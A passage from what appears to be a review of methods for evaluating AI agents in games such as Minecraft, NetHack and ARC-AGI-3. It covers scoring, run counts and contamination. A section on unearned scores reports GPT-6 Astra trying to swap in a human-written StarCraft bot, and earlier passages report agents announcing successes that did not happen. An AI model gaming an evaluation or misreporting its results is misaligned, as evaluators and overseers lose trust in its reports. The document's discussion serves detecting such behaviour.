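| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8 | 17.5 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8 | 4.2 | 8.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.3 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
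| Average of all 13 language models | 5.6 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, one billion steps of practice | 13.6 | 17.6 | 15.3 |
| Three people | 24.4 | 18.9 | 22.1 |

GPT-5.4 came second among the language models on ordinary tasks, but its coordination score was less than half that of the much smaller Gemma 4 31B. Its agents made more trades than any other team, 48.9 per evaluation against 29.3 for Gemini, but revived fallen teammates only half as often. An evaluator who looked only at the total score would miss this weakness in coordination.

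The three human players were members of the research team, so they knew the game unusually well, and they played only one session on Hard. But they scored 22.1% in 455 of a possible 10,000 steps, and none of them died. Many of the language models also survived for a long time but achieved little in that time.

Oddly, the language models' average total was about 6% on Easy, Medium and Hard alike. Tessera and colleagues conclude that most of the models coordinate too unreliably for the difficulty setting to matter. That fits the results for the trained teams, which got worse as the game got harder. Weaker models fail even at the lowest level, so Alem is of little use for measuring how they cope with increasing demands.

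Synchronous tasks were the main obstacle because agents had to choose the same target, walk to suitable positions and act in the same step. In the synchronous tasks that gave no reward for working alone, Gemini earned 18% of the available reward and the next-best language models earned 9%. Handovers were easier because their timing was less strict. The Minecraft run rarely required precise coordination. When all four players had to leave the End to reset a stuck dragon, the reset worked even though they jumped into the void over a period of six minutes.

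To see what the agents relied on, the researchers removed parts of the harness for two of the models. These are the coordination scores on Hard:

| Harness | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 17.5 | 8.8 |
| Without messages | 5.3 | 3.8 |
| Without private notes | 13.1 | 8.6 |
| With reasoning reduced (Gemini) or off (Gemma) | 9.7 | 5.5 |

Messages mattered most, and their value lay in coordination, since they hardly affected ordinary progress. Gemini's messages dealt with timing, which is needed for the synchronous tasks, more often than Gemma's (36% against 22%). Private notes helped Gemini more than Gemma, probably because Gemini used them differently. About 69% of Gemini's notes contained an ordered plan, some with an action for each coming turn. Gemma's notes mostly recorded its position and health, which the next observation would include anyway.

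Six mixed-model teams scored on average 3.3 points lower on coordination than the same models did in single-model teams, but 1.1 points higher on ordinary progress. Coordination also varied with which model played which role. A team of Gemini and two Gemma models scored 5.0 on coordination with Gemini as the warrior and 8.6 with Gemini as the miner. Six teams are too few to explain these differences, but evaluators should not assume that adding a stronger model will improve a team.

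Alem is also well protected against contamination, since remembered knowledge of the game it is based on is of almost no use. Gemma scored 0.7 on coordination when given that game's complete rules but none of Alem's own. It scored 8.8 when given Alem's rules and hints about which targets needed partners. Because the harness gives agents these hints, the benchmark tests whether they can carry out cooperation but not whether they notice when it is needed.

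The models in these tests date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in a different sandbox, an online role-playing world with 100 tasks for teams of 3 to 20 agents. The best model succeeded in 52.0% of the tasks. Communication broke down, agents confused their roles, and teams failed to maintain a shared plan from one round to the next. All four models were small or older, so the percentage is a weak guide to current agents, but the failures are much like those in Alem.

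### Fifty agents and a ration ledger

The startup investor Y Combinator and Olam Labs, which builds environments for AI agents, tested a far larger team of agents. Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) describes how they put 50 GPT-6.1 Sol agents into a Minecraft survival world for three hours with the goal "Build a thriving civilization." The agents could send private messages, write scripts and share files. Like the Gemini team, they acted in the game through tools based on Mineflayer.

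Within 90 seconds, the colony's agents had cut down nearly every tree within reach of the starting point. Ada became the leader, apparently because it was listed first in the agent directory. Other agents asked Ada for approval, and Ada wrote a settlement plan that listed the storage chests, the surviving wheat and the most urgent injuries.

Of the 34 deaths in the run, 22 happened on the first night. An agent called Rafe was mining coal when a zombie appeared, chased Rafe and killed him. Another agent, Vera, killed a zombie and a skeleton while lighting a quarry, then made fertilizer from the skeleton's bone and took it to the farm. A spider killed Vera there.

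The agents became more cautious than the game required. An agent that died lost only the items it was carrying and soon reappeared, but the agents gave up many of their early projects and spent the following nights crowded into shelters. After the third night, Ada told them to stop optional building and distant scouting, and to wait in closed shelters until they received short tasks.

Food was scarce, and this caution can't have helped the agents find it. Another agent, Ines, kept a queue of hungry agents and approved withdrawals from the chests. An hour into the run, Ines let an agent called Lorcan take one cooked fish, with instructions to eat it and confirm the result. 快科技's *50个AI代理在《我的世界》建文明* (2026), a Chinese news report on the experiments, adds that four agents spent 11 minutes deciding who should be in charge of fertilizing one wheat field. It calls the attempt to build a civilization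 a failure.

The colony's agents sent about 5,900 messages, or 39 per agent per hour, nearly 20 times the rate in the Gemini team. That volume is better evidence of bureaucracy than the memorable fertilizer debate, which took only 44 of the colony's 9,000 agent-minutes. Communication is useful, since Alem's agents did much worse without messages, but much of the colony's communication concerned permissions and ledgers for food that the agents did not have.

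Gemini players also died about 25 times as often per hour of play as members of the colony, yet only the Gemini team reached its goal. The goals may partly explain this. It is clear when "Defeat the Ender Dragon" has been achieved, while agents in a colony can believe that they are looking after their civilization by hiding and rationing food. The colony also kept a log of deaths, which may have reminded its agents of the danger. Running the colony again without the log, or with ten agents instead of 50, would show whether the log or the colony's size made a difference.

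Y Combinator and Olam Labs also had GPT and Claude agents compete. In Bed Wars, a Minecraft contest in which teams attack each other's beds, ten GPT-6.1 Sol agents played aggressively, while ten Claude Opus 5.5 agents mostly defended. In Mindustry, a strategy game about building factories and defenses, GPT won six of seven matches between teams of 50. According to 快科技, the GPT agents split the work into small jobs and messaged each other constantly, while the Claude agents acted more like they had a single leader, though they reached agreement fairly democratically.

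The researchers credit the constant messaging for GPT's success in a game that rewards quick reactions. They may be right, in which case a habit that slowed the colony down helped in this game. But evenly matched teams would produce a result at least as lopsided as 6–1 in one out of eight such series, and the teams differed in model as well as organization.

### Recurring strengths and failures

Agents are good at repairing their tools and sharing the repair. Nineteen minutes into the Gemini run, gyldenia warned the others about a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting command and explained how to avoid it. All four agents used a helper function with the fix, in 655 programs altogether. In Bed Wars, a tool fault prevented agents from breaking blocks. The GPT agents found the problem and shared a workaround, but some of the Claude agents concluded that the blocks were unbreakable and gave up. Gemini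 2.5 Pro made the opposite mistake in the AI Village when it took its own misclicks for bugs. An evaluator can easily test whether agents recognize a tool fault by breaking one tool on purpose.

The agents are bad at spreading risk. Astra kept its best equipment in one chest next to its bed. The Gemini team had Janesick carry all twelve portions of blaze powder, and lost them. Hours later, it entrusted all twelve eyes of ender to auratian, even though it had written down other lessons in the meantime. Most human players learn after one such loss to split their valuables between several places.

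Agents' reports are unreliable. One of auratian's programs announced a success that had not happened, because its code sent the message regardless of the outcome. Auratian corrected it two minutes later. Janesick reported coming back with twelve blaze powder one second after burning to death, and gyldenia noticed the contradiction within three minutes. Ada's food plan in the colony required the ration-keeper to check that a hungry agent had eaten before marking it as served. Agents can evidently catch such errors when they check each other's work, but the evaluator should still take results from the game itself, as Faldor and colleagues did when they confirmed the dragon's defeat in the server log.

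Setbacks produce the widest range of behavior. The Gemini agents returned to the dragon after it had killed them 69 times, and they kept revising their rules. After setbacks of their own, Astra farmed potatoes and the colony stayed indoors. Both retreats involved OpenAI models, but the goals, controls and teams differed too much to blame the model. A fairer test would start several agents from the same saved world, take away their equipment at the same moment, and measure how long each one takes to regain its earlier progress.

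## Scoring a run that has no single right ending

Most sandbox runs stop when the time or money runs out, so the evaluator has to decide how much credit unfinished work deserves, and there is no standard way to do this. Luo and colleagues find that evaluation is most standardized for bounded games. In open-ended games, evaluators use the game's own points, milestones, rules that check whether a task is complete, comparisons with a recorded walkthrough, or a judge who watches the run. Of these, points require the least judgment and a judge's ratings the most.

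### The game's own points

Many games have a built-in score that evaluators can easily record. But designers award points to make a game enjoyable, and an agent can often earn them without getting any closer to winning.

To win NetHack, the player has to find the Amulet of Yendor in a dungeon of more than 50 levels and carry it back to the surface. The game also awards points for killing monsters, identifying objects, eating and collecting gold. *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (2022) reports that many teams in a contest for NetHack-playing programs raised their points at the expense of getting deeper into the dungeon. The organizers suggested that counting achievements might work better than points.

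*BALROG* (2024) replaced the points with a measure based on records of human games. For each dungeon level and each experience level, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues calculated how likely a person who had got that far was to win. An agent's progress is the higher of the percentages for the dungeon level and the experience level it reached. The starting point counts as 0% and a win as 100%. A score of 2% means that about one in 50 people who got that far went on to win.

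This measure is much closer to a NetHack player's actual goal, but it can still be misleading. People who reach the tenth level have usually picked up armor and food on the way. An agent that gets there by running down every staircase receives the same credit, although it is far more likely to die soon.

Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026), in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, reported several measures side by side. They compared agents that chose every game command with agents that could only call ready-made routines, such as exploring a level or fighting a monster. The table gives averages for 14 models.

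| Measure | Single commands | Ready-made routines |
|---|---|---|
| NetHack points | 83.9 | 318.3 |
| Progress (BALROG's measure) | 0.69% | 1.98% |
| Deepest dungeon level | 1.19 | 2.88 |
| Tokens per game | 6.72 million | 1.74 million |
| Cost per game | $4.35 | $0.59 |

The routines improved results on every measure, so it is fairly safe to conclude that they help. The size of the improvement is less clear, since points rose 3.8-fold and depth only 2.4-fold. Progress nearly tripled but remained below 2%, so reporting only the ratio would make the agents sound much better at NetHack than they are.

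### Milestones

With milestones, the evaluator decides what counts as progress. *TextQuests* (2025), a benchmark of text-based games, lists the objectives a player must complete to finish each game and scores the agent by the highest percentage it reaches at any point in the run. Someone who knows the game has to write the list, but checking an agent's progress against it is easy if the software can read events from the game.

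Counting milestones treats them all as equally difficult. In the Gemini team's Minecraft run, the agents passed eight of the 13 steps to the dragon in the first 16% of the time. A milestone count would have scored them at 62% at that point, with most of the work still ahead. Reporting when an agent reached each milestone avoids overstating its progress in this way.

A milestone list can also assume a particular route, so it is usually better for a milestone to name a result than a method. Minecraft players can get ender pearls by trading instead of killing Endermen. An agent that trades would fail a milestone called "kill an Enderman" but pass one called "obtain an ender pearl".

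Milestones also don't measure the harm an agent does along the way. *TextQuests* uses a separate harm score, which adds up the agent's harmful actions, weighted by severity. The paper recommends dividing this total by the number of steps when runs differ in length, because a longer run gives the agent more opportunities to do harm.

### Rules that check the state of the game

A program can also check whether the agent has completed a whole task. Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *GameWorld*, did this for 170 tasks in 34 browser games. They added code to each game that reports variables such as the player's position, lives and coins. This gives exact answers, but they had to choose 233 variables by hand, and an evaluator can't easily add such code to most commercial games.

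GameWorld records whether the agent reached the target and how close it came:

progress = (best score − starting score) / (target score − starting score)

The progress score stays between 0 and 1 and counts only the most progress the agent makes at any point. If the task is to collect ten coins and the agent collects six, dies, starts again and collects four, its score is 0.6.

Ouyang and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and interface, pausing the game while the model generated each response and allowing up to 100 actions per task. Success rates ranged from 12.4% to 21.2%, and average progress from 30.6% to 41.9%. The best agent, which used Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 41.9% progress but completed only 36 of the 170 tasks.

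Completed tasks count as 100% progress, so they account for about half of that figure. On the tasks it failed, the agent averaged only about 26% progress. A person who had never seen the games completed 55.3% of the tasks and averaged 64.1% progress overall, which works out to about 20% on the failed tasks, so the person's advantage came from finishing more tasks.

*MineNPC-Task* (Mohan Doss, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes its Minecraft tasks from requests that experienced players made to an agent playing alongside them, such as "collect 20 oak logs". The checks use only evidence from inside the game world. They compare the agent's inventory, equipment and position before and after the task, and also use nearby blocks and creatures and recent chat. In sessions with eight players, GPT-4o failed 71 of 216 subtasks, but this is weak evidence about current models.

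Checking the state of the game world directly protects against false reports from the agent, such as Claude Opus 4.1's claim in the AI Village that it had won at Mahjong. Chat is weaker evidence than the state of the world, because the agent writes some of it. But an automated check covers only the cases its author thought of. For example, a check for 20 oak logs in the inventory would pass an agent that took them from the player's own chest.

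### Single steps and hidden prerequisites

Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) used rules in *MineExplorer* to test how well agents complete chains of steps in Minecraft. They started with 3,382 short tasks, removed those that depended on special knowledge of the game, and combined the remaining 1,497 into chains of up to four steps. The instructions omit some steps, such as making the tool needed to mine a block, so the agent has to work them out. Each run lasts up to three minutes of game time.

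Claude Opus 4.6 did best, completing 77.7% of the single-step tasks but only 23.9% of the longer ones. The table breaks down its results by number of steps.

| Steps in the task | Milestones reached | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| 2 | 56.7% | 32.7% |
| 3 | 55.4% | 20.7% |
| 4 | 53.4% | 12.3% |

As tasks lengthen from two steps to four, the share of milestones reached hardly changes, while the completion rate falls by more than half. Multiplication explains most of this pattern. An agent with an independent 55% chance of passing each step would complete 30% of two-step tasks (0.55²), 17% of three-step tasks (0.55³) and 9% of four-step tasks (0.55⁴), so the completion rate can fall steeply even if the agent is no worse at each step. The earlier drop in milestones, from 78% to 57%, is better evidence that hidden prerequisites hinder agents, though the longer tasks may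 also involve harder navigation.

Writing rules for so many tasks takes a lot of work. Ju and colleagues had a group of Claude agents design the scenes, tasks and rules, and then had people watch a run of each task. The reviewers rejected 22% of the tasks, including 34% of those with four steps. When a single agent wrote the tasks, the reviewers rejected 56%. Without a human check, an evaluator using model-written rules would score agents on faulty tasks.

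### Matching screens to a walkthrough

If the evaluator can't read a game's variables, a program can measure progress by comparing the agent's screen with a recording of someone finishing the game, as VideoGameBench does.

The comparison uses a perceptual hash, a short code that stays nearly the same when a picture changes slightly. One common version shrinks the picture to an 8-by-8 grid of gray squares and records whether each is lighter or darker than average, which gives 64 ones and zeros. The program makes this code for selected moments in the walkthrough and for each of the agent's screens, then counts the positions where the two codes differ. If few enough positions differ, the agent has reached that moment. When the moment comes 30 minutes into a five-hour walkthrough, the agent's score is 10%.

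The method takes little effort once someone has chosen the moments and decided how many differences to allow. If the limit is too high, the agent gets credit for reaching a different room that looks similar, and if it is too low, the method can miss real progress because the lighting or the health bar has changed. The percentage also depends on how fast the person in the recording played. Ouyang and colleagues read game variables partly to avoid such errors.

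Matching screens works best in linear games. It is nearly useless for most of Minecraft, because no two worlds look alike.

### A model or a person as the judge

Some goals have no variable or screen that shows success. *MCU* has 3,452 short Minecraft tasks, such as decorating a cave. A person can watch the recording and rate the result, but that is slow, so MCU has an automatic rater based on GPT-4o.

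The model first writes criteria for the task under six headings: progress, control of actions, use of materials, efficiency, recognition of errors, and creativity. It then looks at one of every 30 frames of the recording and grades the run under each heading from "very poor" (0) to "excellent" (1).

To check the rater, the researchers asked 20 expert players to compare pairs of recordings of the same task. The rater's agreement with them was 91.5%. This is an F1 score, the measure used in the OmniPiano tests, for picking the recording that people preferred, averaged over the six headings. The researchers used only the 236 pairs for which people had named a winner, leaving out those they had judged equal or both bad. The score is therefore little evidence of how well the rater judges close contests, which evaluators often most need to settle.

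The score for task progress alone was 84, ranging from 62 for crafting, where small details matter, to 100 for survival and exploration. Guessing would pick the winner about half the time.

The ratings of single recordings are more encouraging, because the rater was almost as consistent with people as they were with each other. For progress, its grades had a correlation of 0.78 with people's grades, compared with 0.83 between different people. For creativity, the figures were 0.63 and 0.69. In a test with 30 recordings, the rater was 8.1 times cheaper than human raters and 4.8 times faster.

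A model given one frame in 30 can miss a brief event, such as an item disappearing. It may also score runs higher when they resemble how it would play, which is a particular concern if it judges its own runs. Evaluators who use a model as the judge should have people rate a random sample of the same recordings, including close cases, and report how often the people and the model agree. Hiding the agent's name and its comments on its own success from the judge also helps.

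### When the score changes the ranking

Suppose two agents each get five attempts to make an iron pickaxe. The milestones are a wooden pickaxe, a stone pickaxe, an iron ingot and the iron pickaxe.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Milestones reached in each run | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 4, 4, 1, 1, 1 |
| Average share of milestones | 75% | 55% |
| Tasks completed | 0% | 40% |

Agent A scores higher on milestones and agent B on completion. A is the more dependable choice if an iron ingot is useful on its own, but worthless if only the pickaxe counts. The evaluator has to decide before the first run which of these matters, or they may be tempted to choose the score that favors the agent they expect to win.

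On *MineExplorer*'s longer tasks, GPT-5.4 reached more milestones than GPT-5.2 (43.4% vs. 40.9%) but completed fewer tasks (7.6% vs. 9.8%). The difference in completions is about a dozen tasks, so it could be due to chance.

*GameWorld* reports a similar swap, based on more data. Ouyang and colleagues ran the whole benchmark ten times with a large and a small Qwen model. With keyboard and mouse controls, the large model completed more tasks on average (13.8% against 12.7%) but made slightly less progress (30.4% against 30.9%). The difference in progress could be noise, but the difference in completion is less likely to be.

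### How many runs are enough

An agent that succeeds in its only attempt has a measured success rate of 100%. However, the 95% confidence interval, the range of true success rates reasonably consistent with the result, runs from 2.5% to 100%. The lower limit is the success rate at which a result this good would happen only 2.5% of the time. For *n* successes in *n* attempts, it is

lower limit = 0.025^(1/*n*)

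The table shows how slowly the range narrows.

| Result | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 success in 1 attempt | 2.5% to 100% |
| 2 in 5 | 5.3% to 85.3% |
| 5 in 5 | 47.8% to 100% |
| 5 in 10 | 18.7% to 81.3% |
| 50 in 100 | 39.8% to 60.2% |

The single wins in Portal and Minecraft belong in the first row. In the pickaxe example, agent B's two successes in five attempts are also weak evidence that it would complete the task more often than A in a longer test.

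Reporting only the best attempt overstates how reliably an agent succeeds. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten independent tries, since 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

Average scores across many tasks vary less between runs than scores for one game. Across *GameWorld*'s ten repetitions with Qwen models, average progress had a standard deviation of only 0.5 to 1.1 points, although a few games, such as Wordle, varied much more. On progress, Gemini 3 Flash was 1.3 points ahead of its closest rival, GPT-5.2, which was 1.3 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6. If these models vary as much as the Qwen models did, either lead could disappear in a second run.

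Running all the agents in the same set of generated worlds also helps, because one agent might otherwise do better just by starting next to a village.

### Which people to compare with

A human score shows how hard the tasks are, but it depends heavily on who played. *GameWorld* tested two computer-science graduate students: one who had never seen the games completed 55.3% of the tasks, and one who had studied the rules and practiced the controls completed 77.1%. That gap is slightly larger than the best agent's success rate. With only one player of each kind, the effect of practice can't be separated from individual differences.

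Both students had the same limit as the agents, 100 key presses or clicks per task. This puts everyone on equal terms, but people usually play with many quick taps and might have done better without the limit.

Other tests have used as few as one researcher, in Gym-Anything-RT, and as many as 27 people, in Realtime-Bench. BALROG takes its yardstick from a large collection of recorded games, but the people who played them had chosen a famously difficult game, so they were probably better at it than most people would be.

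Which human players an agent should be compared with depends on the claim. The evaluator needs several people who have never played the game to claim that the agent copes with a new game as well as a person does, and experts to claim that it plays at expert level. In both cases, the report should state how much each person had played before, and what information, controls, time and number of attempts they had.

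### Cost and time

Averaging steps over completed tasks alone can make a weak agent look fast. In *MineExplorer*, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 73 steps on the tasks it completed, while a large Qwen model averaged 11 on its own. But Qwen completed only 10.6% of the tasks, mostly the easiest, while Claude also completed longer ones. When each failure counts as the full 1,800 steps, Claude averages 1,091 and Qwen 1,611.

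Qwen's 11 steps are also suspiciously few, since they amount to about one second of play. Five of the weaker models completed between 26.9% and 28.5% of the single-step tasks, which suggests that almost any behavior may complete some of these tasks. Running an agent that presses random keys would show how many.

A limit on actions can be misleading too. In *GameWorld*, the large Qwen model with keyboard and mouse controls completed 14.1% of the tasks when the game paused and 17.1% when it kept running. The live game ran for about six seconds per action, so the same 100 actions gave the agent much more playing time, and the higher score doesn't show that time pressure helped. Ouyang and colleagues warn against comparing the two scores. A report should state the limits in actions, game time and real time.

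The most useful cost figure is often the cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number of successes. An agent that costs $2 per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time costs $10 per success, while one that costs $6 per attempt and succeeds 75% of the time costs $8 per success. Prices change quickly, so reports should also include the number of tokens used.

### Scores the agent did not earn

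In the StarSkirmish contest, language models write programs, called bots, that play the strategy game StarCraft: Brood War against each other. According to IT之家's *直接搬用他人代码，OpenAI GPT‑6 Astra在《星际争霸》AI对战中作弊被抓包* (2026), a Chinese news report, each model has an hour to write its bot in C++. All the bots play as the Protoss, one of the game's three species.

On October 2, 2026, GPT-6 Astra faced Claude Opus 5.5 and Pluto, a human-written bot. *GPT-6 Astra Tried to Replace Its StarCraft Bot With a Human-Written Rival* (Kicevski, 2026) reports that Astra was struggling, downloaded the bot Stardust and tried to use it in place of its own. Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen had developed Stardust in 2020, and the contest's creator, Kai McPheeters, considered it the top-rated human-written bot. McPheeters restored Astra's earlier code and let it continue.

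Both Lane (2026), in *An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft*, and Europa Press' *GPT-6 Astra no duda en hacer trampas* (2026) call this cheating. That is a fair judgment of the score, because the task was to build a bot and a win with Stardust would have measured Nielsen's work. Determining whether Astra ignored a rule or misunderstood the task would require its instructions and reasoning. Professional programmers often reuse other people's code, so instructions for such a contest should specify whether it is allowed.

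An evaluator can do several things to catch unearned scores:

- Record every website and file the agent opens, and block the ones that contain solutions.
- Save the agent's code after each change, and look for large blocks that appear all at once.
- Compare the finished program with well-known public ones.
- Keep the scoring software and its files where the agent can't change them.
- Watch recordings of the best runs and of any run whose score suddenly jumps.

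Restoring the code was a reasonable way to keep a public contest going, but it wasn't enough to make the contest a reliable measure of Astra's ability. If Astra had read Stardust's code, it could still have used the ideas after its own code was restored. IT之家 reports that a few hours later, McPheeters said the repaired bot could beat top competitors. Nobody can tell from this how much of the improvement was Astra's own. Restarting Astra with an empty memory and no access to Stardust would have given a clearer result.

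*MineNPC-Task* has a stricter policy. Its agents may not use commands that create items or teleport the player, and trying one invalidates the run. This rule is clear and easy to enforce, but the evaluator still has to decide how invalid runs affect the success rate. Suppose an agent wins three of ten runs fairly, wins two using forbidden commands and loses five. The success rate is 50% if every win counts, 37.5% (three of eight) if the invalid runs are left out, and 30% if they count as failures.

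It is usually best to count runs in which the agent broke the rules as failures, because the agent did not complete the task it was given. Leaving them out can inflate the score of an agent that breaks the rules mainly when it is losing, as Astra did. The report should also state the number of violations, since anyone planning to use the agent for real work will want to know how often it breaks rules.

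Glitches in the game itself are harder to classify. Kicevski mentions an earlier OpenAI model that used them to finish Sonic the Hedgehog faster, and speedrunners often do the same in contests that permit it. An evaluation can reasonably allow or ban glitches if the same rule applies to every agent. The NetHack teams that collected points instead of going deeper broke no rule, so the remedy was a better scoring method.

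## Testing adaptation with unfamiliar games

An agent can earn its score in a famous game fairly and still show little adaptation, because the model's training data usually contains a lot of help with the game. Walkthroughs give the solution step by step, and fan wikis list the rules and numbers, such as how much damage each monster does. Discussions of similar games teach habits that often carry over, such as not letting a countdown reach zero. A model can benefit from all of this without having memorized a route.

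A win in a famous game does little to show whether an agent adapts well or just remembers published guides. Suppose a good adapter would win 80% of the time, and a poor adapter that remembers the guides would win 70% of the time. The good adapter is then only about 1.1 times as likely to win. In a game that nobody has written about, the poor adapter might win 10% of the time. The good adapter would probably win less often too, but even at 40% it would be four times as likely to win, so a win would be stronger evidence that the agent adapts well.

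Developers rarely publish their training data, so an evaluator usually can't check whether it includes a particular game. The evaluator can instead find or make a game that is unlikely to be in the data.

### Secret, new, generated and disguised games

The most direct remedy is to keep the games secret, as VideoGameBench did with three of its ten games. Secrecy prevents developers from preparing a model specifically for those games. But guides to games from the 1990s have been online for decades, so the model may know the games anyway. A model is much less likely to know a game that the evaluator made and never published. ARC Prize (2026) keeps a set of ARC-AGI-3 games hidden so that nobody can memorize them.

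Developers can practice on published games of the same kind as the secret test games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on ARC-AGI-3's public games and 7.78% on its semi-private ones. The public games may be easier, so the gap doesn't prove contamination. Each test also makes a secret game a little less secret, since running a company's model usually means sending the game's screens to the company's servers.

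A model that finished training before anyone wrote guides to a newly released game can't have learned from them. Using a new release also gives the evaluator a full commercial game for the purchase price. But players publish guides within days, and an agent with web search can read them, so the evaluator has to test early and block the web. Sequels are a particular problem because they keep many of the earlier game's rules, which the model may already know.

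Evaluators can also have a model write new games, as Aggarwal and Welleck did for Gym-Anything-RT, and replace any that leak. But the model draws on games it knows, so the new games often recombine old parts. Developers can also generate games for training. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) describes a system in which a coding agent turns a skill, such as avoiding moving obstacles, into a game with an automatic check for success and a scripted expert player. A model trained on 150 hours of this scripted play did better on public benchmarks than models trained on thousands of hours of human play. A model trained this way may have practiced hundreds of games much like the evaluator's, even if no game appears in both sets.

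The easiest way to reduce a model's reliance on memory is to change a known game's names and graphics but keep its rules. In a disguised Pokémon, the model could not recall "Oak's Parcel" by name. But it might recognize a young hero who chooses a first creature in a small town and then runs an errand for a professor, and the remembered plan would still work. A lower score could also mean that the new graphics are harder to read. To check, evaluators can make the same kind of change to an obscure game. If the score falls as much there, memory probably doesn't explain the drop.

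All four remedies leave the conventions of games in place. Players expect health bars to measure health and keys to open doors, and most new games work that way. An agent that relies on these expectations isn't cheating, since people do the same. But evaluators who call a game unfamiliar should report what it shares with older games, because learning two new rules demonstrates less adaptation than learning twenty.

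### ARC-AGI-3: the newest scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 hand-made puzzle games designed to avoid most of these conventions. Current models still do well on it. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the first three models' scores in the table. The other scores also come from tests that the ARC Prize Foundation ran or verified.

| Model | Tested | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
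| Claude Fable 5.2 | By December 2026 | 81.2% | Not reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | By December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | By December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.78% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 0.43% | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Spring 2026 | 0.18% | Not reported |

The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model keeps, while the Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum. With the adapter, it scored at least 98.4% at every setting from medium up. In the standard harness, maximum effort also cost less than medium, about $26,000 compared with $48,000, because the model needed fewer actions.

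Small models that run offline score almost as well. Faisal reports that the company Tufa Labs won the foundation's 2026 competition with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard with an open model on a single graphics card. The entry tests guesses about the rules with short batches of actions, then records in files which rules it has confirmed or rejected and which scripts are worth reusing.

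### Hidden rules and a score for efficiency

In ARC-AGI-3, the agent receives no rules, no stated goal, no list of objects, and no points for getting closer to the goal. The permitted actions have names like "ACTION3", which don't indicate what they do. The games are turn-based, so a model isn't at a disadvantage if it takes longer to choose an action. At least two people without special training have solved each game.

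The official score, Relative Human Action Efficiency, compares the number of actions the agent used on each level with a baseline from people playing the game for the first time. It then combines the results across levels and games into one percentage. To score 100%, an agent has to complete every level of every game at least as efficiently as the baseline. An agent that tries buttons until something works earns little credit, even if it eventually solves the level. An agent could therefore score 50% by solving most of the games inefficiently, so the score isn't the share of games solved.

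The score counts actions but not thinking, so agents benefit from testing plans before they act. Zeng and colleagues' harness, Schema, has the model write the game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan before acting. Schema scored 98.98% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. However, Zeng and colleagues used the stronger model to rerun every game that scored below 80 and kept the better of the two scores, which raises the average.

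GPT-6 Astra developed something similar without being told to write a program. It described each game in its own compact shorthand and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Marcus (2026), a critic of claims about language models, calls the result impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* but argues that the key question is how robust this ability is.

### Three ways to misunderstand a game

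In spring 2026, the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. To find out why, ARC Prize staff wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare it with the models' reasoning in 160 replays, and checked the findings by hand. They published the results in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

In the most common failure, a model identified an action's effect but not its purpose. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a target picture. Opus 4.7 had identified the action that turned the container by its fourth step and had observed another action apply paint by its sixth, but it never combined the two into a plan.

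Models also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 treated cd82 as a game about falling sand or flooding an area with color, and treated another game as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball at bricks. Models likened others to Tetris, Frogger or Pong. The models then spent their actions testing the rules of those games. Contamination from familiar games can therefore lower a score as well as raise it.

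Finally, a model could win a level without understanding it. Opus finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while wrongly believing that clicking teleported its character. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered. It scored 2.04% on the game. An evaluator who counted the first level as a milestone would have credited Opus with a rule it hadn't learned.

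The two models scored nearly the same but failed in different ways. Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it confidently, while GPT-5.5 often thought of the right idea and then moved on to another. The comparison is somewhat uneven because GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the official test, so the foundation analyzed a separate run in which it was prompted to explain itself.

Some of these failures may have come from the harness, since it is hard for a model to build on a theory when the harness discards the reasoning behind it. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of cd82 when the harness kept its reasoning and condensed its history, whereas no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. In August, NVIDIA (2026) reported an even larger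 effect, with its agent system raising Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%.

Scores in the standard harness have risen from under 1% to 81.2% since spring, so the harness can't explain all of the progress. Memorized solutions are unlikely to explain it because the foundation kept the test games hidden. Practice on similar games is more plausible. One of Frieder's selected entries used weights trained by reinforcement learning, though not on the test games, and large developers may have done something similar. Their agents still had to discover each game's rules during play, so the scores are good evidence of adaptation in small turn-based puzzles, but weaker evidence of adaptation in games that look and work very differently.

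### AI GameStore: new versions of popular games

While ARC-AGI-3 strips out human conventions, AI GameStore keeps them. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *AI GAMESTORE*, argue that the games people invent and enjoy draw on almost every human skill, so a fair sample of those games would be a good test of general intelligence. They built their first 100 test games in three steps:

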